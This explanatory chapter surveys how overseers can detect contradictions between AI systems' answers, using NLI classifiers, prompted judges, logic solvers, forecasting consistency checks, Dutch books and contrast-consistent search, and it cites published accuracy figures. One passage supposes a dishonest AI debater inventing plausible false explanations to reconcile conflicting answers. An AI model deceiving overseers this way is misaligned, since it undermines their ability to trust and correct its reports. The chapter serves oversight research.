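They started with the 275 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI for which "contradiction" was the most common label. No pair had a unanimous label, and on average 62 of the 100 annotators had chosen "contradiction". The judge, Gemma 4 31B, labelled 195 of the pairs as contradictions. The 13 models then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each pair. An explanation succeeded if, according to the judge, the first statement and the explanation together entailed the second, and the explanation did not contradict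 the first.

The most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reconciled 122 of the 195 pairs (62.6 percent). In one pair, the first statement is that a group cooked all its food in a single large clay pot, and the second is that the group used several. The model's explanation was that the pot wore out and the group replaced it several times. In another pair, the first statement gives a very low price for newspaper preprints, and the second gives a price of up to $5. The model's possible explanation was that the low price was for a single copy and the $5 was for a bundle of about 100.

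The success rate depends on how reliable the judge is. Two of the researchers independently assessed 104 explanations from all 13 models and agreed on 79, and the judge gave the same verdict on 65 of those. The published precision and recall imply that the researchers approved 17 of the 79 and the judge approved 21, with only 12 approved by both. The judge was therefore somewhat generous and often approved explanations the researchers had rejected. When Chan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead, it flagged 206 pairs, and the best success rate was almost the same, at 61.7 percent. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was then judging its own explanations.

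The definition of success also requires more than compatibility. To show that two statements are compatible, an explanation only has to describe a situation in which both are true, not make the second follow from the first. For example, if Cassie sometimes runs errands for her colleagues, she might buy coffee every day, but it doesn't follow that she does. More of the 195 pairs may therefore be compatible than the success rate suggests.

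Whether an explanation shows that a flag was wrong depends first on the definition of contradiction used. Under the modal test, the flag is wrong if there is any possible situation in which both statements are true, however unlikely. Under the looser definition that Chan and colleagues use, two statements contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together, so a far-fetched explanation gives little reason to withdraw the flag. The probability that both statements are true is at least the probability that they and the explanation are all true. If the latter is one in a thousand, the two statements may still be extremely unlikely to be true together.

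If an overseer withdrew every flag that somebody could explain away, hardly any would remain. Supposing that there are two bridges reconciles an opening date of 1931 with one of 1934, and even reconciles "the bridge opened in 1931" with "the bridge did not open in 1931". The overseer would be back to the policy that Bowman and colleagues rejected, under which two reports of a sinking boat can never conflict because the boats might be different.

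Whether two answers conflict depends on what each one meant, so the overseer needs to know whether the explanation describes the intended meaning. If the $5 was the price of a bundle, the two statements about preprints did not conflict and the flag was wrong. But MNLI's workers wrote many of these second sentences to say something incorrect about the situation described in the first. For those pairs, an ingenious explanation may give the second sentence a meaning its writer did not intend.

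The explanation about Cassie is different because it adds a fact without changing the meaning of either statement. Her dislike of coffee is still a reason to doubt that she buys it every day, but the errand, if real, outweighs it. The statements did conflict, though not strictly, and the flag was useful because it prompted someone to ask for the missing fact. The study offers some evidence that annotators respond to how easily they can imagine such facts. For every ten additional annotators who had called a pair a contradiction, the odds of a successful explanation fell by about 13 percent.

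The study also gives overseers a reason to be careful about showing a model both statements. The model can often produce a plausible explanation for the difference, whether or not it is true, and a dishonest debater could deliberately give a false one. It is safer to return to each original conversation and, without mentioning the other answer, ask which bridge the answer was about and what happened in the year it gave. If the replies describe two different bridges, the overseer can check a map to see whether both exist.

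## How accurate are automatic contradiction detectors?

An overseer with a few answers to check can return to each conversation and ask what the system meant. With thousands of pairs of answers, the overseer needs software to pick out the ones worth asking about. Published accuracy figures for this software vary widely, partly because the tests differ as much as the detectors do.

### How the detectors work

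Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples, give instructions to a general-purpose language model, or translate texts into logic and run a solver. A trained NLI classifier judges a pair in four steps:

1. The program joins the two texts and converts them into numbers.
2. A neural network computes a score for each label: entailment, contradiction and neutral.
3. The program turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label i is e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).
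4. The program picks the most probable label, or flags a contradiction whenever the probability of that label passes a chosen threshold.

For example, scores of 2 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and 0 for entailment give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The detector would flag this case at a threshold of 50 percent but not at 90 percent. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so it reduces false flags, but the detector may miss more contradictions. Training adjusts the network to make the labels that people chose more probable. The classifier therefore also learns the annotators' assumptions, including reference determinacy. That assumption probably explains many of the false flags on RefNLI.

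A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. The overseer writes a definition of contradiction, adds the texts and asks for a verdict in a fixed form, and may also ask for the sentences that contradict each other. The definition is easy to change, and the model can read a whole document at once. A second program then has to extract the verdict from the reply, which can introduce errors. The program that de Paiva and colleagues used counted keywords in the first sentence of each reply and treated anything it couldn't classify as neutral, so a badly formatted reply that correctly reported a contradiction would count as a miss.

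A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, use one to check a language model's reasoning as the model produces it:

1. The model splits each step of its reasoning into the context it relies on, any background assumptions and a conclusion.
2. A language model translates these parts into SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers.
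3. The solver checks that the formulas are well formed. If they aren't, the language model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. The solver combines the context and assumptions with the negation of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows.
5. A separate check asks whether the context and assumptions come from the given premises or acceptable common knowledge, and whether they can all be true together.

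The last part of step 5 is needed because inconsistent assumptions logically imply any conclusion. If a step scores too low on these checks, the model rewrites it.

An overseer could adapt this method to check whether two answers conflict, given a list of background facts. The solver's result would not depend on the order of the answers, and the solver could test three or more answers together.

### Do language models notice contradictions?

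In small artificial puzzles, models that reason at length before answering have detected many more contradictions than models that answer directly. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave ten models contradictory statements about places on an imaginary map. A simple case would be that A is two miles east of B, B is three miles east of C, and C is four miles east of A. The models had to work out how two of the places were related or flag the statements as inconsistent. Across 380 samples, OpenAI's GPT-4o detected the contradiction 15 percent of the time, while its reasoning model o4-mini did so 98.95 percent of the time. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, detected it only 58.42 percent of the time.

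These figures measure only recall, because every sample contained a contradiction. A program that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100 percent. The samples may also be less varied than one would expect from their number. The study's imaginary map has 20 places, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so all the questions may be about a single set of statements.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 publicly downloadable models on puzzles that contain a contradiction. Each puzzle gave a chain of five rules, from "if X0 then X1" to "if X4 then X5", and at least one irrelevant rule. It also stated that X0 is true and X2 is false, although X0 and the first two rules imply that X2 is true. The models had to answer whether X5 was true with "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". Because of the contradiction, the benchmark counted only "Indeterminate"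 as correct.

Seven of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions and give short, direct answers. Five of these got none of their 40 puzzles right. The other two, which were larger, got one right out of 640. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b scored highest among models with a full set of trials. It also answered "True" correctly whenever the premises were consistent, even with 128 irrelevant rules, so its high score did not come from answering "Indeterminate" indiscriminately.

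The gap between the groups may exaggerate the difference in their ability to detect contradictions. The prompt did not include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, while the reasoning models had limits of at least 6,144. An overseer who wants a detector to report contradictions should explicitly instruct it to do so and allow it enough tokens to reason.

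The order of the statements mattered too. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 90 percent when the contradictory statement came last and 55 percent when it came first. Some other models did better when it came first.

Swapping the two sentences in a pair also changed 49 verdicts in the mathematics study. De Paiva and colleagues give the total as 495, which they explain as five times 93, but that equals 465. The rate is about one in ten with either total. Human annotators had labelled all 93 pairs as contradictions, so each time the verdict changed, the detector had missed the contradiction in one of the two orders. An overseer could run both orders and accept a flag from either, which would catch those contradictions but also collect the false flags from both orders.

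False flags were already common in that study. Llama 3 labelled 35.5 percent of the neutral pairs as contradictions, GPT-4 20.4 percent and Claude 3 8.6 percent. In some cases the models ignored a condition. In one pair, one text said that a mathematical object was known to have a property in a special case, and the other said it was not known to have that property. Both statements can be true if the general case is unsettled.

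### Long documents

Contradictions in ordinary documents are harder to find because the clashing sentences may be far apart. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on documents averaging about 37 sentences, 449 with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 with none. The table compares three methods: asking once, asking several times and taking a majority vote, and asking the model to review its first answer and change it unless it is very confident.

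| Model | Method | Inconsistent documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ask once | 76.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | Majority vote | 78.7% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | Review the first answer | 67.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Ask once | 61.6% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Majority vote | 61.2% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Review the first answer | 26.7% | 11.9% |

When GPT-4o reviewed its answers, it dropped nearly two thirds of its false flags and about an eighth of its correct ones. The weaker Llama model dropped more than half of its correct flags under the same method. An overseer therefore can't assume a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

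A detector can also correctly flag a document without identifying the inconsistent sentence. When asked once, GPT-4o quoted that sentence in only 70.3 percent of the documents it had correctly flagged. Tan and colleagues then joined pairs of inconsistent documents, so each new document contained two inconsistent sentences. With majority voting, GPT-4o flagged 87.8 percent of these but quoted both sentences in only 4.6 percent. If an overseer corrected only the sentences GPT-4o quoted, most of these documents would still contain a contradiction.

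Newer models still make many errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,646 items, which came from the same collection of documents and from another source of step-by-step reasoning. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inconsistent items flagged and the share of consistent items left alone, so guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, scored 77.1 percent. The paper also tested five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of labels and don't write an explanation. The best of these, pplx, scored 73.3 percent. Running pplx on the whole set cost about 3 cents, compared with $4.48 for GPT-6 Sol.

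Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On another task, finding claims that conflicted with a source text or lacked support from it, GPT-6 Sol and pplx both scored about 82.7 percent. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 percent of the responses containing such claims and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent of the rest, while pplx missed 31.5 percent and wrongly flagged only 3.2 percent.

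### A detector trained for one task

The most accurate detector in these studies has a narrow task. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a small language model trained to compare a radiologist's report with nine scores from an image classifier. Each score indicates how strongly the X-ray suggests a particular condition, such as an enlarged heart. The detector should flag a score of 0.6 or more if the report does not clearly say that the condition is present, and a score of 0.2 or less if the report says that it is. Only one of the two inputs is text, but the detector still has to interpret negation, hedging and different names for the same condition.

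In their earlier test, which used reports with inserted errors, a model that saw only the report did well, so a good result did not prove that a checker had compared the report with anything. The new test prevents this by using groups of four pairs. Each group has two reports, one that says a condition is present and one that does not, and each report appears once with a high score and once with a low score. Two of the pairs are consistent and two are inconsistent. A checker that ignores either the report or the score must give the same answer to a consistent and an inconsistent pair, so it can get only half of the pairs right.

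After training on 1,816 examples, the checker flagged 97.7 percent of 262 inconsistent items and 0.6 percent of 262 consistent ones. Before training, the same model flagged 85.5 percent of the inconsistent items and 80.2 percent of the consistent ones. Keyword rules flagged 85.5 percent of the inconsistent items and 24.4 percent of the consistent ones. Training on the exact task made a large difference to this model, though a larger model might have needed less training.

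An automatic labeller extracted the correct labels from the reports, and no radiologist checked them. The main test included only reports that a second automatic labeller had labelled the same way. When Cheng and colleagues dropped that requirement, the checker's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 93.4 percent, although the mix of cases also changed. They had also revised the training method after seeing how an earlier version performed on both tests. The checker is therefore very good at applying one set of labelling rules to clear cases, but nobody yet knows how many real reporting errors it would find.

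### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an overseer compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and 20 of them conflict. A detector with 95 percent recall flags 19 of the 20. If it also flags 5 percent of the 980 pairs that don't conflict, it adds 49 wrong flags. Only 19 of its 68 flags are right, so its precision is 28 percent.

The same calculation for the radiology checker gives about 20 correct flags and 6 wrong ones, for a precision of 77 percent. The table applies other published rates to the same 1,000 pairs. The rates come from different tasks, so the table doesn't rank the detectors.

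| Detector and test | Recall | False-flag rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 95% | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Radiology checker | 97.7% | 0.6% | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| Radiology checker before training | 85.5% | 80.2% | 17 | 785 | 2% |
| GPT-4o on documents, asked once | 76.3% | 39.9% | 15 | 391 | 4% |
| GPT-4o on documents, after review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 13 | 141 | 9% |
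| GPT-6 Sol on claims against a source | 94.1% | 28.8% | 19 | 282 | 6% |
| pplx on claims against a source | 68.5% | 3.2% | 14 | 31 | 30% |

GPT-6 Sol and pplx had the same balanced accuracy, but pplx's flags would be correct roughly five times as often. GPT-6 Sol would find five more of the 20 conflicts.

The radiology figure is uncertain because the false-flag rate of 0.6 percent comes from only one or two mistakes per run. The true rate could easily be twice as high, which would cut precision to about 62 percent. Precision could be even lower in the test with less selective reports. If that test's overall error rate of 6.6 percent applied equally to consistent and inconsistent pairs, the checker would produce 19 correct flags and 65 wrong ones, a precision of 22 percent.

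If b is the share of pairs that conflict, r the recall and f the false-flag rate, then precision, the share of flags that are right, is br / (br + (1 − b)f). With b at 2 percent and r at 95 percent, f has to be about 1.9 percent for half the flags to be right, and about 0.2 percent for nine in ten to be right. A test with a few hundred consistent pairs is too small to confirm a rate that low.

A contradiction rate of two percent is plausible, at least within a single response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, ran 25 models in two modes on prompts chosen to provoke faulty responses. An automatic judge found contradictions in an average of 2.74 percent of responses. The rate ranged from 34.49 percent for one very small model to 0.05 percent for one of the strongest. As models improve and contradictions become rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags will therefore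 be wrong. If only one pair in 1,000 conflicted, the hypothetical detector would raise about 50 wrong flags for each correct one.

Low precision matters less when a flag only starts a review. In the first example, the overseer reads 68 pairs instead of 1,000 and still sees 19 of the 20 conflicts. Requiring a second, equally accurate detector to agree would leave about 18 correct flags and two or three wrong ones, if the two detectors made mistakes independently. But detectors often share mistakes. In the mathematics study, the first five models all gave the same label to 163 of 279 pairs, and eight of those labels differed from the human one.

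### Stating the conditions in the instructions

One way to reduce false flags is to tell the detector exactly what must hold before it reports a contradiction. The instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their judge require it to locate two passages, A and B, that meet all of these conditions:

- A and B are about the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They apply under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same way of measuring.
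- They cannot both be true.
- The response hasn't withdrawn either of them or presented one as a mere alternative.
- Both remain in the response as active claims.

The instructions give the example of an object that is on the observer's left but on the right relative to the direction it faces. A judge that checks the second condition should not flag this pair as a contradiction. The conditions should also prevent the mistake about the special case in the mathematics study. If the judge identifies the two passages, the overseer can check each condition without rereading the whole response.

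Applying the conditions still takes judgement, and a judge can wrongly decide that two passages are about the same bridge. The instructions' examples are also looser than the third condition. One example of a contradiction is a response that calls a function odd and later calls it even. A function that is zero everywhere is both, so the two claims conflict only if the response is about a function that isn't zero everywhere.

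Strict conditions can also cause misses. The instructions exclude claims hedged with words such as "possibly", so a judge that follows them won't flag "it is raining" and "it might not be raining" as a contradiction. If a contradiction occurs only within reasoning that the model should have kept out of its answer, the judge records it as leaked reasoning, not as a contradiction. These exclusions suit a study of response quality, but an overseer looking for errors may want to see both kinds of case. An overseer comparing separate conversations also needs a different rule about withdrawal, because in a new conversation the system can't withdraw an earlier answer that it no longer has access to.

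Even with these instructions, automatic judges often disagreed with people. On 2,500 responses labelled by human annotators, the judge that Wang and colleagues chose, Seed-2.0-Pro, had a precision of 53.7 percent for contradictions. Another model, Hy3, had a precision of 48.8 percent and a recall of 69.8 percent. Training raised a third model's precision from 36.7 to 60.0 percent. The researchers deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, which probably lowered these figures, and many faulty responses, which probably raised them. The study doesn't compare the detailed conditions with a simpler definition, so it is unclear how much the added detail helps.

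### Allowing an "ambiguous" label

A detector with only the three usual labels must choose one even when it's unclear whether two texts share a subject. RefNLI's annotators could label such pairs "ambiguous". Giving detectors the same option would mainly reduce false reports of contradiction caused by unclear references.

Suppose the hypothetical detector moves 30 of its 49 wrong flags to "ambiguous", along with 4 of its 19 correct ones. That leaves 15 correct flags and 19 wrong ones, so precision rises from 28 to 44 percent. But recall falls from 95 to 75 percent unless the overseer also follows up the ambiguous pairs. An overseer who follows up everything still reads the same 68 pairs, but knows what to ask about the ambiguous ones, such as which bridge each answer meant.

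Labels such as "indeterminate" and "ambiguous" need precise definitions. In the puzzles by Islam and colleagues, "indeterminate" could mean either that the premises conflicted or that they didn't settle the question, and an overseer would respond differently to each. A detector that labels every difficult pair "ambiguous" would also hide real conflicts.

An overseer could instead treat low-confidence verdicts as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues found that the decision models' probabilities were too high on average and separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. Some wrong flags would therefore still have high confidence, and some correct flags would be treated as ambiguous.

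### Mistakes in translating text into logic

Solvers reduce errors of inference. A language model may lose track of a long chain of rules or change its verdict when someone swaps two sentences, but a sound solver given the right formulas does neither. It may run out of time on a hard problem, and should then report that it couldn't decide. LogicTrack gives partial credit to steps the solver couldn't decide, because they may be valid.

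The solver works only from the formulas, so it can't correct a bad translation. The table shows how the two answers about the bridge could go wrong.

| Translation of the two answers | Solver's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| year(b) = 1931 and year(b) = 1934, where b is one bridge | Inconsistent | Correct flag |
| The same formulas, but the answers were about two different bridges | Inconsistent | False flag |
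| year(b1) = 1931 and year(b2) = 1934, but b1 and b2 are the same bridge | Consistent | Miss |
| opened(b, 1931) and opened(b, 1934), with no rule that a bridge opens only once | Consistent | Miss |

All four translations are well formed, so a syntax check would accept them all. A translation that dropped "might" or "in the special case" would also pass, and could lead the detector to flag a contradiction where there is none. LogicTrack's separate check on the assumptions can catch some such errors, but it relies partly on a language model's judgement, which brings back some of the uncertainty the solver was meant to remove.

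Hu and colleagues' results show that the solver's check is an imperfect guide to correctness. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial deduction puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.5 answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, but 64.29 percent of its reasoning steps failed verification. So many failed steps alongside so few wrong answers suggest that many of the steps were sound and that the translation failed or left out something obvious, though a right answer can also follow from bad reasoning.

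Passing the solver does not guarantee a better answer. LogicTrack rewrites reasoning steps until they pass, so a higher pass rate is partly a product of the method. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed verification from 46.26 to 16.05 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 61.93 to 54.55 percent. LogiQA was an exception for that model, whose average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 70.68 to 78.49 percent.

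An overseer can look for translation errors by having two models translate the answers separately and checking whether the solver gives the same result for both translations. Many solvers can also list a small set of formulas that conflict. A person can compare these with the original wording and might find, for example, that one symbol stands for two different bridges. This comparison can't reveal contradictions the solver missed, because a solver that finds the formulas consistent has no conflicting set to list.

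## What can a consistency checker learn from contradictory answers?

A detector that compares two answers has to determine what each one means and how they are related. An overseer can skip much of that work by choosing questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way. For example, the overseer could ask for the probability that a planned bridge will open by 2030 and, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that it will not. The two numbers should add up to 1, so the overseer can tell that 0.7 and 0.5 are inconsistent without interpreting any text.

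### Questions with a known relation

Fluri and colleagues describe these checks with two relations, P among questions and Q among answers. The overseer must know that whenever P holds among some questions, Q holds among their true answers. In the bridge example, P is "the second question is the exact negation of the first" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to 1". The check has four steps:

1. Write questions x₁, …, xₙ for which P holds.
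2. Infer that Q holds among the true answers, even though nobody knows them.
3. Put each question to the system separately and test whether Q holds among its answers.
4. If Q fails, the system's answers cannot all be the true ones, so at least one is wrong.

Step 3 is usually simple arithmetic. The same person or program wrote all the questions, so there is less room for the mistakes that detectors make with free text, such as treating two different bridges as the same one.

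Fluri and colleagues first tried this on chess, where software already plays far better than people. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.05 across rotations and reflections in 20.2 percent of 200,000 random positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at zero after Black made that move.

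Leela wins most of its games despite such errors, so its playing strength would not have revealed them. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The second test checked forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, against four rules. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so a predicted 100-metre world record should not get slower in later years. Forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for GPT-4 when prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both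 together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness explained less than a fifth of the large rewording violations. The new prompt almost eliminated large negation errors but did not help with the other rules, so a system can start passing one check without becoming more consistent in general. The apparent rise for Bayes' rule amounts to only five of 51 sets of questions.

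The third test concerned legal decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed each suspect's criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects, the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. The rule connecting P and Q is less secure here than in chess, because it assumes that a worse record should never help a suspect, which is a principle about bail and not a law of logic. Most people would accept that principle, but a violation proves an error only to those who accept it.

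### Turning a conflict into a profit

The event failing to happen doesn't prove a probability of 0.7 false, so why is it wrong to give the bridge a 0.7 probability of opening by 2030 and a 0.5 probability of not opening by then? The usual explanation treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement comes true. A bettor sells the system both tickets for 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.2 whether or not the bridge opens in time. If the probabilities added up to only 0.8, the bettor would buy both tickets for 0.8, collect 1, and again gain 0.2.

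A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit divided by the combined face value of the tickets. For the bridge, that is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1.

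The same number is a lower limit on the system's largest error. Whatever the right probabilities are, at least one of the stated ones is off by 0.1 or more. If the right values are 0.6 and 0.4, both stated values are off by 0.1, and if the right values are anything else, one of them is off by more. The overseer still can't tell which stated probability has the largest error.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events concerning a stock's return on the next trading day, putting each question in a separate session. The average incoherence measure ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95 percent of the questions the same way in all five runs, so an overseer who only repeated each question would have found few contradictions. Its incoherence almost vanished when the researchers asked about all 14 events at once. To find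 conflicts, an overseer should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, where the system cannot adjust one number to fit another.

More recent models still fail these checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave to a question and its negation should have summed to 1, but the squared gap averaged 0.047, as large as if every pair had missed by about 0.22. In contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. However, a language model identified the related outcomes, so its mistakes could have affected the scores.

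The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should sum to 1, but the size of the gap can be a poor guide to how serious a conflict is. The pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, both miss 1 by 0.1, but the second pair implies that the chance of the event not happening is both 11 percent and 1 percent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses a betting rule based on logarithms, which penalises errors near certainty more heavily. Under this rule, the first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057.

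### When a question is not an exact negation

These checks prove an error only if the questions really have the logical relation that the check assumes. Suppose a program writes "Will the bridge open after 2030?" as the negation of "Will the bridge open by 2030?" If the bridge never opens, the answer to both is no, so the statements are contraries, not contradictories. A careful forecaster could give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a check that expected a total of 1 would wrongly report an error. For contraries, the total only has to be no more than 1.

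Small differences in wording can also make two statements overlap. "At least half of senators will be women" and "at most half of senators will be women" are both true if exactly half are, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1. Forecasting questions come with detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and two questions with opposite titles can have rules that are not exact opposites. Paleka and colleagues had a second language model reject such pairs.

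Checking that the questions are related as intended brings back some of the judgement the design was meant to avoid, but it is easier than comparing free text, and a person can audit it before any forecasts exist. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to write related questions and another model call to screen them. The screen accepted 1,580 of 1,581 negations, but only 369 of 404 sets of alternatives that were supposed to cover every possible outcome exactly once. The researchers then read 50 accepted examples of each kind and found no mistakes.

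Some accepted negations may be wrong even if a random sample of 50 contains no errors. If 5.82 percent were wrong, a sample that size would contain none of them about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.0582)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. This hardly matters when a forecaster fails half the checks. But if the forecaster fails only 3 percent, faulty questions could in principle account for every failure, and the overseer would have to read the flagged questions before blaming the forecaster.

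### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Forecasting models that contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by incoherence and by Brier score, the rankings had a correlation of 0.91. An overseer can therefore learn something about which model to trust years before the outcomes are known.

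How closely inconsistency tracks forecasting error depends on the check. Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, across a range of models and settings. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the simple negation check, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more inconsistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The researchers add that stronger models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. An overseer also can't use a correlation across models to decide which of one model's answers to believe.

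A more direct test is to remove the inconsistencies and see whether accuracy improves. Replacing inconsistent probabilities with the nearest consistent ones is mathematically guaranteed to reduce the total squared error. If the overseer changes the forecasts from 0.7 that the bridge opens and 0.5 that it doesn't to 0.6 and 0.4, the error falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the bridge opens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. But if the bridge opens, changing 0.7 to 0.6 makes that individual forecast less accurate.

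Yuan and colleagues give a similar example about an election. A system gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible because every win by five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent forecast is 45 percent for both. If the right figures are 40 and 30 percent, this change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

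One solution is to train a language model to read a group of related questions, together with GPT-5.1's forecasts and its reasoning for each, and to produce new forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7 percent, about as much as when the forecasts were simply adjusted to the nearest consistent numbers. Averaging ten separate forecasts of each question, without reconciling related ones, improved the score by 6.6 percent. Much of the gain in accuracy is therefore available without a consistency check, but the conflicts did help once the model could see why the forecasts differed.

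An earlier attempt by Paleka and colleagues had less success. Their program generated related questions for GPT-4o mini and adjusted the model's forecasts so that nobody could profit by betting on the differences between them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

### Comparing explanations

Many claims can't easily be paired with a related question that has a numerical answer, so some checkers compare free text instead. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to compare the explanations a model gives when it assumes a claim is true with those it gives when it assumes the claim is false. The consistency score is 1 − φ, where φ is the average probability of contradiction.

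The method assumes that a model with firm knowledge will stay consistent even when told to assume something false. For example, it will name Canberra as the capital of Australia whether it is told to assume that Sydney is the capital or that Sydney is not. The method combines a score for this consistency with how strongly the model prefers "true" to "false" as its verdict. If both are high, the system answers immediately. Otherwise it searches for evidence, and it can use the most contradictory explanations to decide what to look up.

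The combined score matched the models' real accuracy better than their own stated confidence did. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. In a test of identifying false claims among those that required several steps of reasoning, the full system with GPT-4o scored 0.76 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best of four competing systems scored 0.68. Part of that advantage may come from how the system searches for evidence.

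A contradiction between these explanations is much weaker evidence than a violation of Q. The model has not claimed that both are true, because the prompt told it what to assume each time. A model that knows the answer but argues both sides as instructed will get a low consistency score, while one that firmly believes a falsehood may get a high score by repeating it under both assumptions.

Vague explanations can also get a high score. According to the paper, a model that hedges should score lower, for example when two explanations overlap "without clear logical opposition". But under the paper's formula, text without clear opposition has a low probability of contradiction and therefore a high consistency score. The NLI model's errors add to this problem.

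### Searching for truth inside a model

So far, conflicts have served to expose errors. Some researchers have gone further and used consistency to find the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for them in a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

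1. Take many yes-or-no questions and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of the "Yes" group from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", to reduce the effect of the words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a simple function that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call its results p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

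The probe is trained without being told which answers are correct. Training minimises the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises the probe for answering 0.5 every time, which would otherwise minimise the loss.

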